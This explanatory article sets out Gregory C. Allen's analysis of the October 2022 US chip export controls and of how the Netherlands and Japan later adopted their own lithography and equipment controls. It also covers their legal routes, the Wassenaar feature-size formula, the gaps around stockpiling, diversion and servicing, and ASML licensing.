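# Gregory C. Allen on Dutch and Japanese Participation in US Chip Export Controls

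## The October 2022 US controls and Allen's case for bringing in allies

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. On 7 October 2022 the United States issued controls that restrict sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The controls broke with more than two decades of US trade policy, and the US government justified them by citing China's use of such chips in its nuclear weapons and missile programmes. American companies make many of the essential machines in a chip factory, but Dutch and Japanese companies make others, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan had committed to similar controls at the time.

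Gregory C. Allen has argued since 2022 that the US controls will last only if the Netherlands and Japan apply them too. The Wire China described him in 2023 as one of the most influential policy analysts in Washington on this subject. Allen worked in market analysis at the space company Blue Origin, then spent three years at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy. In April 2022 he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (CSIS 2022). A year later he became director of its new Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies. By December 2025 he was the center's senior adviser, and in April 2026 he announced in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* that he was leaving. He now runs Decision Tree Research, an independent firm he founded, according to his speaker's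 biography for SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry trade fair.

### Who makes the machines

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. Deposition machines add thin films of material, lithography machines project the circuit pattern with light, etching machines remove material along that pattern, and process-control machines measure the result and look for defects. A factory that lacks any one of these types of machine cannot produce chips.

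In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), Allen and his CSIS colleague Emily Benson describe which countries supply which chipmaking equipment. US companies are the only or dominant suppliers in several categories, including deposition, etching and process control, and nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on their equipment. The Netherlands and Japan dominate lithography. In 2019 they held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that shine light through a patterned plate, or photomask, onto the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The next most advanced use immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (immersion DUV). Japanese companies also dominate electron-beam lithography tools and resist processing tools, which handle the light-sensitive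 coating that takes up the pattern.

According to Allen and Benson, China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese state of the art, and its best machines were still prototypes. They conclude that the United States holds strong "chokepoints" (steps in production for which China has no other supplier), but that the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints are stronger.

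### What the October 2022 rules restrict

Allen and Isaac Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, distinguish four kinds of export control in US law. The differences matter because allied governments do not all have the same kinds.

| Kind of control | What triggers the licence requirement | Main US instrument |
|---|---|---|
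| List-based | The item itself | The Commerce Control List of goods, software and technologies |
| End-user | The recipient | The Entity List of foreign organisations |
| End-use | The purpose, even for items on no list | Rules on weapons of mass destruction and, since October 2022, on advanced-node chips |
| Services | The help that someone gives, even with uncontrolled goods | The US persons rule |

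The October 2022 controls start with the type of chip a factory makes. Chips count as advanced-node if they are logic chips at 16 nanometres (nm) or below, DRAM (short-term memory) at 18 nm or below, or NAND (long-term storage) with 128 layers or more. The nanometre figures refer to generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

Allen and Benson then sort the equipment into two groups. Advanced-node equipment consists of 11 types of machine used only to make chips beyond those thresholds. The Commerce Department put these machines on its control list, so a US company needs a licence to sell one to any factory in China. Node-agnostic equipment includes many more types of machine, which can help to make advanced chips but are also used for older ones. For these, the department chose an end-use control, which requires the seller to get a licence only if the factory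 makes advanced-node chips.

SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, has plants on both sides of the controls' technology threshold. Some had achieved mass production at 14 nm by 2022, while many others make older chips, such as 28 nm or 55 nm. The 14 nm plants cannot buy advanced-node or node-agnostic equipment from US companies. The 28 nm plants can still buy node-agnostic and older equipment, but not advanced-node equipment.

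When a Chinese-owned factory needs a licence, the department applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Allen and Benson call this a ban in practice. Foreign-owned factories in China get milder treatment. If the owner comes from a country that the United States trusts, officials decide case by case, and shortly after 7 October they gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying for their Chinese plants. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary of commerce for export controls, said in February 2023 that there would probably be a cap on how advanced those plants could become.

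The controls leave China room to make ordinary chips. In remarks that CNAS (2022) published, Estevez said that the rules did not impede production at 28 nm and above, "things for washing machines and the like". But a rule that treats two plants of the same company differently works only if the seller knows what each plant produces. Allen acknowledged this difficulty in his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), where he wrote that there was reason to suspect some Chinese firms of deceiving US suppliers to get advice for their advanced production.

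Besides machines, the rules cut off the components inside the tools and the American specialists who support the industry, as Sheehan (2022) pointed out in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*. The restriction on components is meant to stop China from building the machines it can no longer buy. The restriction on people comes from the US persons rule, which requires Americans and US companies to get a licence to support advanced-node production in China, even if every item involved is foreign and uncontrolled. The rule had previously applied to work on weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston explain that the Commerce Department extended it by making the novel judgment that helping to produce advanced chips could amount to supporting such weapons.

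Before October 2022, according to Allen's testimony, equipment companies helped Chinese customers with factory planning, installation, repairs and troubleshooting on advanced production lines, and industry sources told him that some had also done contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. The new rule took effect immediately. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis written in the following weeks, cites reports that ASML had told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. It also counts at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms who were US citizens and might have to choose between their job and their citizenship.

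The US can also control foreign-made goods through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies if their makers used US technology or, in later versions, certain US-origin parts. In October 2022 the government used the rule chiefly to stop companies anywhere from supplying China with advanced chips made with US technology. It did not broadly extend the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment until December 2024. Machines that Dutch or Japanese companies built at home and serviced with non-American engineers therefore stayed largely outside the October 2022 rules.

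### Why the United States could not do it alone for long

US officials knew about this weakness from the start. In October 2022 they told reporters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", and admitted they had no commitments from allies yet. *A Seismic Shift* reports that companies made the same point, saying Chinese buyers would "revise their shopping lists".

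Allen and Benson made the fuller argument after the January 2023 deal in which the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls. By then the gamble had succeeded, which made it easier to present as sound, but their reasoning does not depend on the outcome.

In the short run, the United States had enough leverage to act alone. The 11 types of advanced-node equipment had no foreign substitutes, and China's own equipment industry was tiny, so a Chinese factory that lost its American suppliers could not replace them.

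However, this lack of substitutes was partly a result of the market. Developing a competitive machine costs billions or tens of billions of dollars, and a Dutch or Japanese company that competed with an established American rival could expect a small and unprofitable share of sales. Most did not try, even though they had advanced skills in closely related fields.

The US controls could have changed that calculation. With American companies shut out of the large and growing Chinese market, a Dutch or Japanese company could have had that market to itself, which might have made the development costs worth paying. Backfilling is the term for foreign firms selling China the equipment that US firms may no longer sell. Allen and Benson add that once the new suppliers had established themselves in China, they could have used that base to compete with American companies in the rest of the world. The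 United States would then have lost revenue and strengthened its competitors, with almost no effect on China's military technology.

Allen and Benson give two reasons why the US government acted before its allies had agreed, despite this danger. Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation would have let them buy more. The United States also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

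### How much time allied help would save China

The argument rests on two estimates. Allen and Benson write that, working alone, China would probably have needed decades to replace the equipment that the United States had stopped selling, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it could have been "back up and running in as little as a year or two". The value of allied participation is the difference between these estimates. Both are their own judgment, and the paper does not derive them from a model or from data on how long earlier machines took to develop.

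The shorter estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the American machines have no substitute and a rival product would cost billions to develop, a year or two looks optimistic even for a company with related skills. People in the industry expected China to move faster than the longer estimate suggests. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said in a 2021 interview that if the West shut China out, the Chinese could do everything themselves in 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, thought that the US measures would slow China for "two to five years, not 10". *A Seismic Shift*, which quotes both, also gives reasons to expect a slower pace, including a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion.

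These forecasts measure slightly different things. Wennink was speaking of a complete Chinese industry and Brown of the delay that the controls would cause, and Wennink's company had sales in China to lose. But the value of Dutch and Japanese restraint depends heavily on how long China would need on its own. If it needs decades, their restraint gives the United States a very long lead, but if Brown is right, the lead is a few years at most. More recent news favours the faster forecasts. In the summer of 2026 *The AI Power Podcast*, which Allen hosts, discussed a report by the news site The Information that a Shanghai company had begun to manufacture immersion DUV machines. That equipment is not among the types that US companies had stopped selling, and a first machine is far from a competitive one, but the report suggests that China could close a fifteen-year technological gap in less than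 fifteen years.

Wennink's remark also contains an objection to the whole policy, namely that restrictions push China to build its own equipment, and that restrictions by three countries push harder than restrictions by one. In his 2025 testimony, Allen accepted that controls strengthened China's wish for self-sufficiency, but he distinguished that wish from the ability to achieve it. Fear of future controls was enough to make the Chinese memory maker YMTC start removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls yet applied to the company, and more than 800 people worked on this full time. But China also came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without any US export controls. Allen attributes the slower progress in chipmaking equipment to the far greater complexity of the machines. The comparison is good evidence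 against the claim that controls always speed up Chinese development, but it does not establish that they slow it down. Allen himself says that the chip controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms.

### What the United States needed from the two governments

Allen and Benson conclude from this analysis that the Netherlands and Japan should prevent their companies from selling China the equipment that US companies had stopped selling it, and should keep their own advanced lithography equipment out of China.

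A ban on backfilling protects the effect of the American rules and mostly requires Dutch and Japanese companies to forgo business they do not yet have. A ban on advanced lithography requires ASML and its Japanese competitors to turn away existing customers. The United States could not achieve the same result by restricting its own sales, since American companies do not make these machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments also had to consider Chinese retaliation.

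Allen and Benson held out some hope that the commercial loss would be small. The United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all planning to subsidise new chip factories, which might buy enough of the equipment that China could not to make up for the lost sales. They conceded that this would take "more than a few strokes of luck".

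## The January 2023 deal: what Allen inferred and what the rules contained

On 27 January 2023, after talks with US national security officials in Washington, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to bar some shipments of their most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three governments announced the agreement, so *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023) relied on people familiar with it. Allen and Benson thought the governments kept quiet hoping to avoid Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to work out.

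A fuller account was not possible until the Dutch and Japanese governments published new regulations, and even these might not contain all the terms. The Dutch government could, for example, adopt a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers without publishing the decision. In March 2023 Allen and Benson therefore tried to reconstruct the terms from public evidence about which machines Dutch and Japanese companies make, the US aims evident in the October 2022 controls, and what Dutch law allowed the government to do.

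### What sources confirmed and what the authors inferred

Allen and Benson had sources for two of the deal's terms. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to CSIS that it restricted exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and prevented backfilling.

The paper's more specific claims are inferences, which Allen and Benson held with varying confidence. They thought the lithography restrictions "most likely" reached down to immersion DUV, and that the deal likely covered components for lithography machines. They called a restriction on consulting services "more speculative", and wrote that the deal "may have" extended to a much broader set of equipment, materials and chemicals. They also expected both governments to follow the United States in treating Chinese-owned factories more strictly than foreign-owned factories in China.

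Allen and Benson worked from the confirmed terms to the specific ones by assuming that the United States had asked its allies for rules with the same aims as its own, adapted to what each country makes. Because the US rules targeted advanced-node chips, they asked which lithography machines a factory needs to make chips at 16 nm or below. This is a sensible way to work out what US negotiators wanted, but it is a less reliable guide to what they got, since the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own aims.

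### Five types of lithography

Allen and Benson rank five types of lithography from most to least advanced: EUV, immersion DUV, dry argon fluoride (ArF), krypton fluoride (KrF) and I-line. Immersion DUV and dry ArF machines both use 193 nm laser light, but an immersion machine has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows it to form finer patterns.

EUV was the easiest type to agree on, because the Dutch government had stopped licensing its export to China in 2019. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how this happened. In 2018 the government had given ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. To block the sale, US officials could have required a US licence if American components made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, but an audit found that they did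 not. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, and in July 2019 White House officials showed Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. In 2026, after a report of US concern, ASML denied having sold an EUV machine to China, according to Reuters.

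I-line machines were in wide use by the mid-1980s. They are useless for advanced-node chips, so Allen and Benson saw little reason to restrict them. That left KrF machines, which date from the late 1980s, dry ArF machines from the late 1990s, and immersion DUV machines from the mid-2000s.

The authors had several reasons to expect the deal to draw the line at immersion DUV. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had recommended that the three countries presumptively refuse licences for EUV and immersion machines to limit Chinese production at 16 nm or below. The October 2022 controls later used the same threshold. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had also called these two types of machine China's most important chokepoint. Finally, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment already marketed Chinese alternatives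 to foreign KrF and dry ArF machines, though they were inferior.

Allen and Benson also thought a line at immersion DUV made diplomatic sense, because the rest of Europe would accept it more easily than a ban that extended to dry ArF or KrF. Most Chinese factories make older chips, so the line would mainly limit their future progress.

### The Wassenaar calculation

Allen and Benson found a further clue in Dutch law. The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement whose members, including Russia, set a common list of controlled dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) by consensus. Each member requires licences for the goods on the list and decides for itself whether to grant them. The Dutch government could therefore tighten its policy on any listed machine without a new rule.

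The list includes lithography scanners and steppers that meet either of two conditions. The wavelength of their light must be shorter than 193 nm, or their "minimum resolvable feature size" must be 45 nm or less. The European Union (EU) copies this test into its own control list, which EUR-Lex (2022) reproduces. Officials calculate the feature size with a formula:

feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

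The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a higher value allows finer patterns. K is lower for more demanding manufacturing processes. The list fixes K at 0.35.

An advanced immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its feature size is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. It meets neither condition, because its feature size is above the 45 nm limit and its wavelength is not shorter than 193 nm. It would need an aperture of about 1.50 to reach the 45 nm limit. EUV machines meet the wavelength condition because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

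Allen and Benson concluded that the Wassenaar list allowed the Dutch government to restrict only EUV machines, which it was already doing. Russia had made clear that it would veto any change to the list. Any new Dutch lithography controls in the January deal therefore had to go beyond both EUV and Wassenaar. This is the paper's strongest inference because it follows from published rules and simple arithmetic.

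### Patel's objection

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that older machines can make much finer patterns than this formula implies. With quadruple patterning, the machine prints lines four times as far apart as the chip requires, and deposition and etching then produce the lines in between.

SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, published just after the deal, works this out for chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The finest metal lines in TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm. With quadruple patterning, the machine only has to print lines that repeat every 160 nm, which means 80 nm features. A dry ArF machine with an aperture of 0.93 can do this at a K of 0.385, which is well above the physical limit of 0.25 and slightly easier than the 0.35 in the Wassenaar formula. By the same method, the best KrF machines could make the lines for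 TSMC's 16 nm process, and immersion machines could make those for its 5 nm process. Patel conceded that this would cost more, but estimated that even doubling lithography costs would raise the cost of a 14 nm wafer by only about 19 percent. To stop Chinese production at 14 nm, the three countries would have to restrict dry ArF and the better KrF machines too.

Allen and Benson replied, correctly, that the Wassenaar formula does not account for multiple patterning. But this determines only what the Dutch government could control under the list, and Patel was asking what Chinese factories could do. Allen and Benson accepted that Patel might be right about that in theory, but thought that in practice a factory with only older equipment would find it extremely difficult to make advanced chips at competitive quantity, quality and price.

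They offered no cost estimate to compare with Patel's. They themselves also mentioned that large subsidies allow Chinese companies to put market share ahead of profit, which makes a high price less of an obstacle. On the other hand, Patel's calculation shows only that the lenses are good enough. Every additional step can introduce defects, and the factory has to align the layers with great precision. Patel acknowledged that alignment matters but did not work out what each generation of chips would need.

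Later experience supports Patel's general point about multiple patterning. According to a Center for a New American Security report described by TrendForce (2025), Chinese chipmakers were using the technique on older immersion machines to get closer to leading-edge chips. But Allen and Benson wanted immersion machines restricted as well. They disagreed with Patel about dry ArF and KrF machines, and the report does not show that Chinese companies have made advanced chips with those.

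### The legal route

The Dutch government could not rely on the Wassenaar list to control immersion DUV, so it needed another legal basis. EU export prohibitions require the consent of all member states, and a new Dutch law would have had to pass a parliament in which the governing coalition had a thin majority. ASML believed such a law would be necessary.

Allen and Benson thought the Dutch government could avoid both problems by using Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for use in weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. They thought the US government's references to China's nuclear and missile programmes were truthful but also served to remind the Dutch government that it could invoke Article 4.

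The Dutch government chose Article 9 instead. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, explained the choice in a letter of 8 March 2023 to the lower house of parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). Article 9 allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the government could do so by ministerial order. Schreinemacher wrote that the government would also propose a change to the Wassenaar list, but that Russia could block it.

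Allen and Benson were therefore right about Wassenaar, and right that the cabinet could act without a new law or the agreement of other EU countries, but they named the wrong article. Article 4 depends on a link to weapons of mass destruction, while Article 9, which the government used, let it put the machines themselves on a national list and require a licence for every export outside the EU. The order's explanatory note mentions weapons of mass destruction, but also advanced conventional weapons and the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies.

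Two years later, Allen and Goldston found that US allies generally have the legal power to impose some controls on chipmaking equipment outside the multilateral lists. They concluded that a lack of legal authority could not by itself explain why allied rules differed from American ones.

### The Japanese rules

Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, about three weeks after Schreinemacher's letter, but finished its detailed rules before the Netherlands did. The economy ministry issued the rules on 23 May and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, one of several translations of allied rules from Allen's center. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) had reported in February that the ministry could impose the controls by amending an ordinance under the Foreign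 Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

The Japanese list added immersion DUV, as Allen and Benson had predicted. Much of the list went beyond lithography, to cleaning, deposition and etching equipment. Allen and Benson had mentioned this broader coverage only as a possibility. WTTL's *Japan Joins US, Netherlands on Semi Equipment Controls* judged the list's scope wider than that of the previous year's US restrictions.

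Japan's rules apply to exports to every country and do not single out China, but the type of licence required depends on the destination. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that companies can use a general licence for destinations such as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. For China, they need a special licence that covers only specific goods for an established trading partner, or possibly a separate licence for each export. The Japanese government denied that it was aligning itself with the United States. Clarke's *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions* reported that the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, spoke of Japan's responsibility "as a technological nation".

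### The Dutch rules and the line within immersion DUV

The Dutch government published its order on 30 June 2023 in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It took effect on 1 September. Besides lithography machines, the order lists three kinds of equipment for growing or depositing thin layers, EUV pellicles (membranes that protect the photomask), and the equipment to make those pellicles. Bits&Chips noted in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that the deposition controls affected a second Dutch company, ASM International.

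The order also covers specially designed parts, which confirms Allen's inference about components. The evidence on consulting is less clear. Companies need a licence to export the technology required to develop, produce or use the listed machines, which limits the transfer of know-how, but the order does not specifically list consulting.

To bring immersion machines under control, Dutch officials kept the Wassenaar formula and its 45 nm limit but lowered K from 0.35 to 0.25. The table shows the effect for the best lenses of each type, with feature sizes rounded to the nearest nanometre.

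| Type | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size at K = 0.35 (Wassenaar) | Feature size at K = 0.25 (Dutch order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.93 | 93 nm | 67 nm |

At the lower K, a 193 nm machine falls below the limit if its numerical aperture is about 1.07 or more. No dry machine does, because the numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. So far, the Dutch order matches the forecast exactly.

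But the order covers a machine only if its overlay is also 1.50 nm or less, meaning that it can align a new pattern with an earlier one on the same wafer to within that distance. SemiAnalysis had recommended that regulators consider overlay. The condition left the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion machines free of Dutch control. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the company needed Dutch licences only for the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

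ASML had predicted this more accurately than Allen and Benson. Schreinemacher's March letter referred to the "most advanced" immersion machines without defining them, and in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) the company took this to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors. Allen and Benson had treated immersion DUV as a single category, as the US commission had done. Schreinemacher wrote that the government had made its controls as precise as possible, to avoid unnecessary disruption and keep competition fair. It expected only 24 licence applications initially and 20 per year after that.

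The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i came under Dutch licensing a year later. In October 2023 the United States had restricted sales of both models to some advanced Chinese factories, citing their American parts, and members of the Dutch parliament had asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own order to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). From 7 September ASML had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government to export these two models. ASML called this a "technical change" in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch rules were now close to what Allen and Benson had expected, although they still did not cover immersion machines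 with an overlay above 2.40 nm.

### Licensing in practice

A licence requirement restricts exports only if the government refuses licences, and the forecast is harder to check on refusals. Officially, the Netherlands has no presumption of denial. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) describes a case-by-case assessment and adds that "this is not an export ban". The order does not distinguish between Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories, but exporters must name the end user, so officials can make that distinction themselves.

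ASML's message to its customers suggests a stricter policy. According to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, the company warned Chinese buyers not to expect NXT:2000 series machines from 2024. The government had licensed some shipments for 2023, but then partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says this affected a small number of customers in China. These decisions are consistent with the predicted unpublished presumption of denial, but do not prove that one existed.

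### Extensions in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands extended its controls to more deposition and cleaning equipment, and to inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or less. The amendment, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), also added software for optimising DUV patterns. It began to control upgrades as well as new machines by adding equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1 percent. Japan proposed in January 2025 to extend its own controls to testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

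Allen and Benson had also expected the Dutch government to seek EU-wide controls, partly to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands alone. Schreinemacher told parliament in 2023 that the government was seeking European support, but doubted that many countries would adopt the Dutch list, since few of them had such equipment. In September 2025, the European Commission added the most advanced immersion machines and several other items from the Dutch list to the EU's own, effective 15 November.

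The EU list applies in every member state, including Germany, a major supplier of components for chipmaking equipment. Allen and Benson had wanted Germany to join the agreement. But the Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) shows that the older immersion machines, including the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained under national control, as did most of the equipment that the Netherlands had added in April. The Dutch government still decides on its own which of these items need a licence, and it defends that freedom. In November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to a US bill to restrict ASML's business in China by saying that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

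## Gaps in the Dutch and Japanese rules: delay, diversion and servicing

The Dutch and Japanese lists cover many of the same machines as the American one, but a list is only one of the four kinds of control in US law. In March 2025 Allen and Goldston compared US allies' powers to impose each kind. The table gives their findings for the three countries in the January 2023 deal (WMD means weapons of mass destruction).

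| Kind of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-based | Multilateral lists plus national additions, which can single out China | EU list plus national additions, which apply to all destinations outside the EU | Multilateral lists plus national additions, with stricter licences for some destinations |
| End-user | Entity List, which includes the chipmaker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura | None (the EU has to use sanctions instead) | List of organisations linked to WMD or certain military uses |
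| End-use | WMD, some military uses and advanced-node chip production in China | WMD, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Services | WMD, some military uses and advanced-node chip production in China | WMD and some military uses | WMD |

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, described the deal's practical effect in Senate testimony in February 2023, before either ally had published its rules. He said the deal would not limit what Dutch or Japanese citizens did to support advanced-node production in China, and that neither government would create an equivalent of the Entity List or adopt controls aimed at China's own equipment makers. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore keep selling China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Allen and Goldston quote this as an accurate summary of the rules two years later.

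The Dutch order controls specially designed parts for the machines it lists, so Chinese toolmakers cannot freely buy those parts. American companies, by contrast, can no longer legally supply these toolmakers with components or technical expertise, according to Allen's 2025 testimony.

Allen and Goldston also identify a difference in licensing. The United States generally reviews license applications with a presumption of denial, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not. Japan may therefore approve a sale that the United States would almost certainly refuse, even if both countries list the same machine.

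### The cost of delay

The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls in March 2023, five months after the US rules, and did not enforce them until that summer. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

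These figures do not separate stockpiling from ordinary growth. Allen told the Senate that China would probably have expanded its chip production massively whatever the United States did. But without stockpiling, it is hard to explain an increase of more than 70 percent just before the rules took effect, with most of the imports coming from the Netherlands and Japan.

Both governments eventually acted under existing laws. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance caused the delay.

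The purchases also added to a stock of machines that will need maintenance for years. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking.

### Diversion

The Dutch government calls its export policy "country-neutral". The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document likewise rules out controls directed against any state or group of states.

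Allen and Goldston think this approach repeats an American mistake. In 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling certain processors to four Chinese organisations working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which supported nuclear weapons research. After that, it generally blocked sales of advanced chips to customers working with the Chinese military, but other Chinese companies could still buy them. Shell companies passed the chips on to the military, and a 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that US firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military procured. The October 2022 controls therefore applied to all of China. Allen and Goldston want allies to adopt China-wide rules too.

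The comparison with chips probably overstates the risk of equipment being diverted, because a lithography machine is much harder to pass on unnoticed. A buyer could more easily hide what the machine is producing than transfer it to someone else.

Companies can also get around a national control by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began requiring individual licences for exports of fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals. Allen and Goldston cite a 2023 World Bank analysis showing that Japanese companies moved production of these chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which would have extended its controls to goods made abroad with Japanese technology.

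The case is imperfect evidence against country-neutral rules, since Japan had aimed its controls at a single country. Those controls did not apply outside Japan, and a China-specific Dutch or Japanese rule would have the same weakness. But chemical production is easier to relocate than lithography machine manufacturing. The danger of relocation is greater for simple spare parts and for services, which a company could provide from within China.

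In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and no supporting evidence had become public by late July, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). If the suspicion is correct, enforcement failed, and a stricter policy towards China would not have helped, since the Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV exports there in 2019.

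Gilli and colleagues think that Chinese engineers could learn about components and some design choices from a diverted machine, but could not gain the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to build and run such machines competitively. People can bring some of that experience with them. The article mentions reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory produce an EUV prototype.

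### What service teams do

Equipment makers also legally provide expertise to Chinese factories through their service businesses. Their engineers install, repair and troubleshoot equipment, supply parts and software updates, and train the customer's staff to get the most out of the equipment. US companies may still provide these services to Chinese factories that make older chips.

In the 2023 CSIS paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Allen discussed why the United States restricted such help for advanced production. The US government wanted Chinese companies to shut down advanced production lines they had already built, or convert them to older chips, which a ban on new machines could not achieve by itself.

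The policy did not have this effect at SMIC. In August 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had been selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining since at least July 2022. Allen thought SMIC had needed more skill with its existing machines, but not necessarily more machines, to progress from these chips to a phone processor. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had received significant foreign technical advice before and after October 2022, though after that date only from people the US persons rule did not cover.

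This is the most direct evidence that foreign services helped China make advanced chips after the US controls began, but it is thin. The sources are anonymous, and the advisers could as easily have been Taiwanese or South Korean as Dutch or Japanese. SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020, so much of the development preceded the US controls.

YMTC, the memory maker, fared worse and had to abandon its plans for a 232-layer chip, though perhaps only temporarily. But the US controls restricted its access to both new American equipment and services, so its setback does not show how much the loss of services alone mattered.

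Even a government that wants to restrict only advanced production will struggle to separate help with advanced chips from help with older ones. Nearly all the equipment for chips at 10 nm and below can also make chips at 14 nm and above, and Allen's sources said that companies sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of it between these generations. So what engineers teach a customer on an older production line may also be useful on an advanced one.

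### What ASML may service in China

Dutch and Japanese law restricts services only if they support particular uses. The Netherlands follows the EU rules, which require a licence for help related to weapons of mass destruction, to military use in a country under an arms embargo, or to military goods that someone has exported illegally. Japan can restrict services that support weapons of mass destruction. Neither government has adopted the US view that help with advanced chips can count as support for such weapons. A Dutch or Japanese engineer can therefore advise a Chinese factory on 7 nm production without a licence if the work involves no controlled goods or technology.

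This condition matters for ASML because the Dutch order may require a licence for a replacement part or technical information, even though Dutch law does not restrict the engineer's work itself.

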